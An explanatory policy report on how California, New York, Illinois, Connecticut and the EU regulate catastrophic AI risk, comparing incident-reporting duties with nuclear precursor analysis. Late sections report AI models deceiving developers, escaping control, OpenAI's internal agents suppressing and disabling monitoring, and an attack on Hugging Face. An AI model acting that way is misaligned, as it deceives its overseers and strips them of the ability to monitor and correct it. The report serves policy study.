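# Catastrophic and existential risk in AI statutes: can a law regulate rare disasters without a reporting regime?

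## What counts as a catastrophic risk, and what is a reporting regime?

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and four American states (California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut) passed binding laws on the risk that a very capable AI model contributes to mass death, enormous damage or a loss of human control. In the same period, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. California's law has applied since January 2026 and Connecticut's since October 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress at the start of December 2026.

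These laws differ in what a developer has to tell a government. Some require a company to notify an agency within days of a dangerous event, while Connecticut's requires it to run an internal channel for warnings. The difference matters because these disasters are rare, and an authority that has never seen one depends heavily on what developers disclose. The claim that a law on rare disasters cannot work unless an authority receives reports is separate from the claim that such reports are enough to make it work, and a person can accept the first while doubting the second.

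### Frontier models and tail risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Since capability is hard to measure, lawmakers usually use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the model's numerical parameters, or weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. Both CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, and Fine's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* mistakenly express compute thresholds in operations per second. The laws count total operations, however fast they are performed. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would reach California's threshold after a million seconds,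 or a little under twelve days.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates, not figures from an official register, but they show roughly how much the choice of threshold matters. Compute is also known to be an imperfect measure of danger. When California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

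Most of the duties in California's law apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

These laws address tail risks, which are outcomes that are very unlikely in any one year but very harmful if they happen. Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill 5,000 people. The average toll is five deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody dies.

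### The American definition

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The activities include storage as well as development, use and deployment, so a badly guarded server can create a catastrophic risk before any public release. In the incident the model must also do at least one of the following:

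- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, 51 serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. The model need not be the main cause, so a model that helps a group release a pathogen falls within the definition even if the group bears most of the blame. Property includes intangible property, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

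The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It doesn't settle, for example, whether a one-in-100,000 chance of an engineered epidemic is material. The statute leaves much of that judgement to the developer, which sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI framework, a published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This is a large gap for tail risks, because people disagree about how likely they are.

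The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model in a thousand unconnected extortion cases at $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single case would come near the threshold. A coordinated campaign is harder to classify, and the statute does not define "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among its unsolved questions when one incident begins and ends, and how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments.

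The cyberattack clause has a condition about human oversight that the weapons clause lacks. On a plain reading, the cyberattack clause does not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, whatever the damage, because a human supervised the conduct.

The definition also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, including lawful military use. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

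Other states have largely copied this text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds, conduct and exclusions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) adopted the same two figures. The figures look more like a political settlement than the result of a calculation. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the New York act required 100 deaths or serious injuries. California's vetoed bill used a damage figure of $500 million.

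State laws use these numbers to define the risks that a developer must assess and disclose, but proposals have begun to use them for a different purpose. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would use them to set the point at which the government could ask a judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### The European definition

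The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the businesses that build products on the model and the people who use them. *Article 51* relies on this definition to classify models.

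The European Union defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the standard rises as those models improve. A risk that any cheap, older model poses to the same degree is not systemic in this sense, however serious it may be.

A model enters the category if it has such capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can amend the compute threshold without a new act of parliament, whereas in California a state department can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

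The European definition sets no casualty or damage threshold, doesn't require a single incident, and doesn't list specific conduct. The thousand extortion cases could count toward a systemic risk, and so could large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models names expressly. But the definition is vaguer than California's. A developer in California can work out whether a scenario involves 51 victims, while the Commission, and eventually the courts, must decide what counts as a "significant impact" on the European market.

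### Where extinction fits

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. Neither definition mentions it, and both set their thresholds far below it, since 51 people are roughly one in 160 million of those alive. These laws cover existential risk only as an extreme case of something they already include, such as a weapon that spreads without limit or a model that nobody can bring back under control.

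This design is sensible in part, because a law that applied only to proven threats of extinction would almost never apply, and a developer that guards against a model escaping its control and killing 60 people has to study the same mechanism that might kill far more. But the two risks call for different levels of safety. Engineers might tolerate a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 60 people. The same chance of extinction would amount to an average of about 800,000 deaths a year, not counting any loss of future generations. The state laws impose the same duties and the same maximum penalty for both.

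Some routes to an existential disaster also fall outside the American definition. For example, people might gradually hand important decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back, without any single incident causing the disaster. The EU's reference to "society as a whole" could more easily cover such a case. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would add a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own.

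### Four ways information leaves a developer

Publication gives the regulator and the public the same information at the same time. California requires large developers to post their frontier AI frameworks online, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments before or at the release of each new frontier model. Because rivals and attackers can also read these documents, developers may remove trade secrets and security details, provided they keep the full text for five years. Publication works well for plans and general findings, but it is a poor way to describe a weakness that someone could still exploit.

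A periodic filing goes to an authority on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including use before release. The default is every three months, but a developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. The New York State Legislature instead required the regulator to agree to any different schedule. These filings matter because an unreleased model triggers no public report, even if the company's staff use it every day.

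An incident report follows an event. California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident" for the events that trigger the reporting deadline, most of which involve actual death, injury or damage. The EU's term is "serious incident."

In the remaining channel, the developer answers a request from the authority. The authority decides what to ask for, whereas in the other three channels the developer selects most of the information, because it writes the assessment, chooses what to summarise and first judges whether an event qualifies. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, lets the state's emergency agency and attorney general obtain the report of a developer's independent auditor on request, subject to redactions. SB 53 gives the California office no comparable power to demand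 documents, although the attorney general may have powers under other laws.

Employees can also disclose information outside the company, and SB 53 protects safety staff who warn the attorney general or a federal authority. The developer does not operate this channel, which depends on an employee being willing to take a personal risk.

### From a duty to a regime

A legislature can impose a duty about a risk without giving anyone the means to check whether companies comply. With income tax, for example, the duty is to pay, and the reporting regime consists of the annual return, the filing date, the employer's separate record of wages, the tax office that compares the return with that record, and the fine for not filing. Without the regime, the duty would still be law and honest people would still pay, but the state could not tell who had paid what they owed.

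Connecticut's law comes close to imposing duties without requiring reports to the state. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, developers must set up anonymous reporting channels for staff, investigate warnings of catastrophic risk and take immediate action to eliminate dangers. The reports go to the company's officers and directors each quarter. If a company investigates badly, the state will probably learn of it only from an unhappy employee or after an accident.

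California's SB 53 tries to do more. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), describes it as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The checking is less developed, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

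In this report, a reporting regime is a legal duty to give defined information by a deadline to an authority that can act on it, with a consequence for failing to report. A weakness in one of these five parts can make the others ineffective.

The trigger is the event or date that creates the duty to report. If the trigger requires harm to have occurred, the authority won't learn about near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find that the EU's definition of a serious incident rests mainly on harm that has already occurred, while California's includes one kind of event that can qualify before anyone is hurt, a model deceiving its own developer.

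A reporting regime specifies what a report must contain. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. That is enough information to alert an official, but not enough for an engineer to reconstruct a failure.

How soon a developer must report an incident depends as much on when the reporting period starts as on how long it is. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This leaves less room for a long internal debate about whether one has been "discovered".

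A reporting regime needs a designated recipient with powers to act on the reports. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and allows it to pass them to other parts of government, but does not authorise it to halt a model.

A penalty for failing to report gives a company a reason to disclose bad news about itself. In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Fine also points out that the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

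Even a reporting regime with all five parts has limits. An authority can punish a failure to report only if it learns from a whistleblower, an auditor, a victim or the press that there was something to report. A truthful, punctual report can help prevent harm only if somebody can act on it in time. The table compares the instruments by their incident reports and leaves out publication and periodic filings.

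| Instrument | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient and powers | Consequence for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Date, reasons, short description, any link to internal use | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; reviews and passes on reports | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
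| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; reviews and passes on reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, large developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Date, reasons, short description | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; can also obtain audit reports | Civil penalties |
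| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | None for reports to the state | None | None | None; staff warnings go to company leadership | None for silence towards the state |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Description and measures taken | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, under the voluntary Code of Practice | European Commission; also designates models | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
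| Council of Europe convention | None for developers | None | None | None; the duties fall on states | None for developers |

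## Why can a regulator not wait for disasters and learn from them?

Regulators learn a great deal from ordinary accidents. People die on the roads every day, so a transport ministry that lowers a speed limit can compare deaths before and after and see within a year or two whether the change helped. The same method gives almost no information about a disaster that may happen once in a century or never.

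### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial carries the same unknown probability p of a disaster, and that the trials are independent of each other. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If an event does not occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n.

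As an illustration with invented numbers, ten developers working for five years give 50 trials, counting each developer-year as one trial. If no catastrophe occurs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/50, or 6% per developer-year. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore not rule out a rate of nearly 6%, which would mean a catastrophe about every 20 months across the ten developers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or three centuries with ten developers.

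A clean record also does little to distinguish between rates below the bound. If the true rate were 1% per developer-year, the ten companies would cause a catastrophe about once a decade, but there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing none in five years, or 50 developer-years. At a rate of 0.01%, that chance would be 99.5%. Someone who believed in the higher rate would therefore have little reason to change their mind after five years without a catastrophe.

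The first disaster would not let a regulator estimate the risk precisely either. An existential disaster would leave no one to make the estimate. After a single catastrophe in 50 developer-years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.05% to 11% per developer-year, a more than 200-fold range.

These figures are optimistic because the rule assumes independent trials and a constant probability. AI developers train their models in similar ways, so all ten developers' models may share a weakness, and their 50 developer-years would then provide less evidence than 50 independent trials. The models also change, so the probability may not be constant. A regulator who thinks only last year's models resemble next year's has just ten developer-years of evidence, which raises the bound to about 26%.

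### What precursors add

A precursor, or near miss, causes little or no harm but is a step on a path to a disaster. An intruder might copy a model's weights and never use them, or a model might break out of its test environment and then stop. If every disaster of a given kind has to pass through such an event, its rate is a product:

disaster rate = precursor rate × probability of a disaster given a precursor

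Suppose the ten developers had four precursors in their 50 developer-years, a rate of 8% per developer-year, and that one precursor in 1,000 leads to a disaster. The disaster rate is then 0.008% per developer-year, or one disaster in about 1,250 years across the ten companies. This rate is 750 times lower than the bound from the rule of three for the same companies over the same period.

The precursor rate is based on a count of four events, which is small but puts the rate between about 2% and 20%. The one-in-1,000 chance that a precursor becomes a disaster is only an assumption. At one in 20 the disaster rate would be 0.4%, and at one in 100,000 it would be 0.00008%. Most of the uncertainty remains, but it now concerns a narrower question: how close did this particular event come to a disaster? Engineers can investigate that by finding out which safeguards held and testing how often those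 safeguards fail.

Some precursors are also more likely than others to end in disaster, so the analyst adds up their conditional probabilities of disaster and divides by the years of observation. If one of the four events had a one-in-100 chance of ending in disaster and the other three a one-in-10,000 chance each, the total is 0.0103 and the rate is about 0.02% a year. The most dangerous event accounts for 97% of the total. If its developer did not report it, the regulator's estimate would be too low by a factor of 34, even though the regulator had received reports of the other three.

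### How the nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made calculations of this kind for decades. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020), an independent review committee recommended in 1978 that the agency analyse precursors from real plants. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an inquiry called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up the programme.

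The analysis starts with licensee event reports, which federal rules require plant operators to file. The Idaho National Laboratory, working for the NRC, checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of an emergency cooling system. In the years before 2020, it reviewed about 300 to 400 reports a year and screened out about 85% of them. NRC analysts study the rest, and can sometimes dismiss an event with a rough calculation based on pessimistic assumptions.

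For the others, the analysts use a computer model of the individual plant. Its event trees map the ways a fault can develop, and its fault trees map the combinations of broken parts that would disable a system. The analysts mark whatever actually failed as failed and keep the usual failure probabilities for everything else. They then consider what the crew could have done to recover, and add up the probabilities of the remaining routes to core damage, meaning damage to the reactor's fuel.

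When an event such as a sudden shutdown or a power cut has set an accident in motion, the analysis gives a conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would lead to core damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a storm cuts off a plant's electricity and one of its two backup generators does not start. The second has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and if it fails, the crew has a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time. The conditional probability is 1/50 × 1/20, or 1 in 1,000, even though the second generator ran and nobody was hurt.

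If equipment was defective but nothing set off an accident, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability over the time the defect lasted. For example, if a faulty pump raises the rate of core damage from one in 100,000 a year to five in 100,000 a year, and nobody notices for three months, the increase is four in 100,000 a year for a quarter of a year, or one in 100,000. When both calculations apply, the programme uses the higher result.

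The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page lists the threshold for a precursor as one in a million, with a higher threshold for shutdowns and power cuts at some plants to exclude routine cases. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. The NRC considers significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress. In its June 2026 notice of one of those reports, the NRC (2026) stated that no event at a commercial power plant had met the reporting criteria in fiscal year 2025.

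Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. A backup generator may have been out of order for a month, which is not alarming by itself, but the other generator may have been down for maintenance for five of those days. Analysts find most such overlaps only by comparing several reports from the same plant. The reports are incomplete, because operators do not usually have to report the failure of one unit among several that do the same job. The NRC gets some of the missing information from inspection reports and conversations with its regional staff.

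The list of significant precursors includes some narrow escapes. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40%. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in September 1977, a pressure relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The analysts put the chance of core damage at one in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, and part of the core melted.

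The Ohio event was already on record, but the programme did not yet exist, and the NRC calculated the one in 1,000 figure only in retrospect. Davis-Besse therefore supports reporting near misses, but it also suggests that reporting is not enough, because somebody has to analyse the report and warn the other plants.

In the latest figures, the programme had fewer events to study. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports. The first screening removed 141, and nine of the other 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor, the failure of a backup generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, reached the programme through an inspection finding. The operator had issued no event report for it, even though the industry has strict reporting rules.

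From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten years in its history. The United States has 95 operating reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so each reactor had a precursor about once every 13 years on average. No American reactor suffered core damage in that decade. From this fact alone, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.3% per reactor-year on the probability of core damage, which would still allow an accident somewhere in the country about every three years. The NRC learns much more from the precursor analyses, including which events contribute most to the risk. Two of the 74 events, both involving a loss of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, and failures of backup generators over the last three years equalled the highest number on record.

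The NRC also found no statistically significant increase in precursors, and treats this as evidence that its oversight works. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with seven or eight events a year, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate rise.

### Where the method fails for AI

Nobody has a model of an AI disaster that compares with the NRC's model of a power plant. Nuclear engineers agree on the outcome they want to prevent and on the equipment meant to prevent it. AI researchers have no agreed list of the obstacles between, say, a model's helpful answer about a pathogen and an epidemic, and no failure rates for them. Developers also cannot see part of the path. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may notice that its model assisted with a weapon, or that somebody stole the weights, without ever learning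 what happened next.

Deliberate action makes this worse. The NRC excludes security-related event reports from its precursor programme, so the nuclear example offers no ready method for sabotage or theft. An attacker may wait to strike until a backup is out of service, and so might a model trying to get around its developer's controls, whereas a pump does not break down because its backup is unavailable. Multiplying separate failure rates, as in the generator example, would then understate the danger, possibly by a lot.

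AI is also changing much faster than nuclear reactors. In its report for 2024, the NRC found no new ways for components to fail over the previous decade. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argues that past deaths from AI are a poor guide to extreme risk, because there have been too few to show a trend and they involve current systems rather than the future ones people worry about. Precursors also come from current systems. A weak model that gets out of its test environment may have nowhere to go, while a much stronger one that gets out could be a serious danger. Each escape would count as one precursor, but the conditional probability of disaster might differ a thousandfold, so analysts would have to estimate it again for each generation of models.

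They would also disagree about it. NRC staff and a plant's operator can settle an argument about a generator by looking at how often such generators have failed. For an AI model, one expert might defend an estimate of 1 in 20 and another an estimate of 1 in 100,000. In the example of the ten developers, those estimates give disaster rates that differ by a factor of 5,000.

AI regulators cannot yet copy the last step of the nuclear programme, which is to calculate a probability, but precursor reports would still be worth having. An authority could use them to see that three companies had the same weakness, or that a problem came back after a developer claimed to have fixed it.

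Regulators have hardly begun even to collect information on precursors, since the EU and California mostly require reports only after harm. Gomez and colleagues designed an eight-step test for deciding which AI incidents to escalate and tried it on ten cases. The test includes a step for near misses, but it excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they label a near miss. It is evidently hard to define AI precursors well, even for people trying to catch them.

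### Are the probabilities too unreliable for law?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two well-known critics of AI forecasting, think that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI should play no part in policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one. It then goes through the ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate.

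One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to look at similar past events, as a car insurer does, but there are none. Another is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to infer how often large ones occur. Their calculation is close to the precursor method. Incident reports could in time provide data on small AI failures, but nobody has a theory that would connect those failures to catastrophes.

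That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which AI experts and practised forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. The experts' upper quartile was 12%, at least a hundred times the forecasters' lower quartile.

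A track record also cannot show whose estimates of rare disasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. The second overstates the risk of every event less likely than that, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting.

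*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because anyone can check who has been right about AI progress. That is a fair defence of forecasts about next year's models, but not of forecasts about tail risks, where nobody can tell from the record who is right. A reader's comment under the original essay raises a stronger objection. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and the reader asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agrees that a policy should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but adds that it should also do some good if the risk is high.

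The objection has much less force against a duty to report. A legislator may be unable to tell whether the annual risk of a catastrophe is one in 100 or one in 100,000. A ban on the largest models might be right in the first case but a serious mistake in the second. A duty to tell the state when a model escapes its developer's control makes sense in both, so the legislator can decide on it without a point estimate. If the risk is high, the reports may give warning in time, and if it is low, they will help show that a ban is unnecessary.

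Requiring reports still takes some judgement of probability. To use Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, nobody requires companies to report on alien invasions, because the chance of one is too small to justify the paperwork. Reports take staff time, and a leaked one could help an attacker. But AI incidents also cause ordinary harm, such as stolen data and broken systems, so the reports would have some value even if catastrophe were impossible.

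Narayanan and Kapoor take a position close to this one. They want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and to adjust policy faster in response to new evidence. A well-designed reporting duty could meet both conditions. They mainly object to restrictions on development, which the argument for reporting does not justify. A law that let an official halt a model would need a stronger case, and that case would depend on the disputed probabilities.

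### The evidence dilemma

California's lawmakers had access to a version of this argument before they passed SB 53. In September 2024, the month he vetoed the earlier bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges an "evidence dilemma", which the National Law Review explains as the challenge of governing systems without a large body of scientific evidence. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described the dilemma in 2026, a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

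Bommasani and colleagues take no side on any particular bill. They accept that experts disagree about the probability of severe and perhaps irreversible harm, but deny that this is a reason to wait. They note that policymakers can often demand randomised trials in medicine, but that the science of AI is too immature for this. They therefore count simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the history of other technologies as evidence, alongside harms already observed. They also recommend "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that leave the government better informed for its next decision. A legislature can then act early while still uncertain, because the first law is mainly meant to provide evidence on whether a stricter one is necessary.

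This is a good way out of the dilemma as long as the law collects the right evidence. One of the report's principles is a system for reporting adverse events, meant to monitor the effects of AI after deployment. Such a system would detect common harms quickly because there would be many of them, but it would be much less useful for tail risks. A near miss with an unreleased model happens before deployment, so monitoring after deployment would not catch it. If the duty to report begins only when people have been hurt, the reports will provide evidence about disasters only after they happen.

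## What does California's frontier AI law require developers to tell the state?

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American statute on catastrophic risk from frontier models. In its findings, the California Legislature declared that timely incident reports are essential to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The sections that create duties are much narrower than this finding, which seems to call for collecting near misses, since an emerging risk may not have hurt anyone yet.

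### Who has to report

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can begin before the model is finished. Later rounds of training count toward the total. For example, a developer passes the threshold if it uses 9 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

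The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. A company with a model above the threshold and $400 million in annual revenue must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. It does not have to write a frontier AI framework or send the state anything about internal use.

California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy, written by academics, cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited this warning in opposing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. These groups wanted a weaker bill overall, but they were right on this point, since a model that can help someone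 make a pathogen is no less dangerous when its developer earns less than $500 million.

### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include the capabilities that would lead it to consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must also explain how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

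The act sets no minimum standard for any of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers only have to describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it rarely uses them.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that hides an incident, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. A company can also weaken an earlier promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

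Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include this information in a system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a new model.

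The duty begins when a developer makes the model available to a third party, but access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A model can therefore go through months of outside testing before the public learns anything about it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill partly because it would formalise what the leading companies were already doing. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. On this account, the publication rules mostly keep companies publishing what they already published. The confidential filings changed more, because they gave a state office information that the companies did not have to publish.

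### Summaries of internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary, by default every three months, of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models.

The word "any" limits the duty to assessments the developer has made. A developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and then do what it described, but the act doesn't directly require it to assess a particular internal model by a particular date. If a framework provides for one assessment a year, the office might receive one substantial summary a year, whatever the filing schedule. The act also doesn't list what a summary must contain, so a developer could comply by summarizing a hundred-page assessment in a few paragraphs.

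Inside the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. The act lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the summaries. An official who read an alarming summary would have no express authority under the act to forward it.

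The trade groups objected that quarterly filings were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. The second concern is serious, because a collection of documents on the dangers of every leading company's unreleased models would be a valuable target for theft. Putting less detail in the summaries would reduce that risk but also make them less useful to the state.

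### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident, and a developer has to report an event only if it fits one of them.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, is a reportable incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer could never get the copy back, but it would have nothing to report under this clause until somebody was hurt, and it might never learn of the injury.

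Harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk" also counts. The phrase is ambiguous, but it most naturally means that a disaster large enough to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk must have happened. A court might read it more broadly to include the first losses from a cyberattack that is still spreading. This category is the only one in which property damage alone can create a duty to report.

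Developers must report loss of control of a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. If a model escaped its developer's control and erased a bank's records, this clause would not apply unless someone was physically hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage under this heading, but the statute does not. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold.

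Deception is the only category that clearly requires no harm. It has four conditions:

- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer;
- it thereby subverts the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour;
- the manner of the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A model that lies to a customer does not meet the first condition. On a plain reading, a model that openly breaks through a security control does not meet it either, although that may be just as dangerous.

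The exception for evaluations is reasonable because developers test whether a model will deceive them, and if every positive result were reportable, the companies that tested most would have the most to report. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a developer could not rely on it if a model deceived its supervisors during a test of its hacking skills.

The condition about increased risk gives the developer much more discretion. A model that conceals a failed test from an engineer has deceived its developer, but people could disagree about whether this makes a disaster with 50 victims materially more likely. The act provides no baseline or method for the comparison, and the developer makes the first judgement.

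In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether this was a critical safety incident depends on whether an agent actually suppressed alerts or disabled monitoring outside a relevant test, whether it used deception, and how much this increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential.

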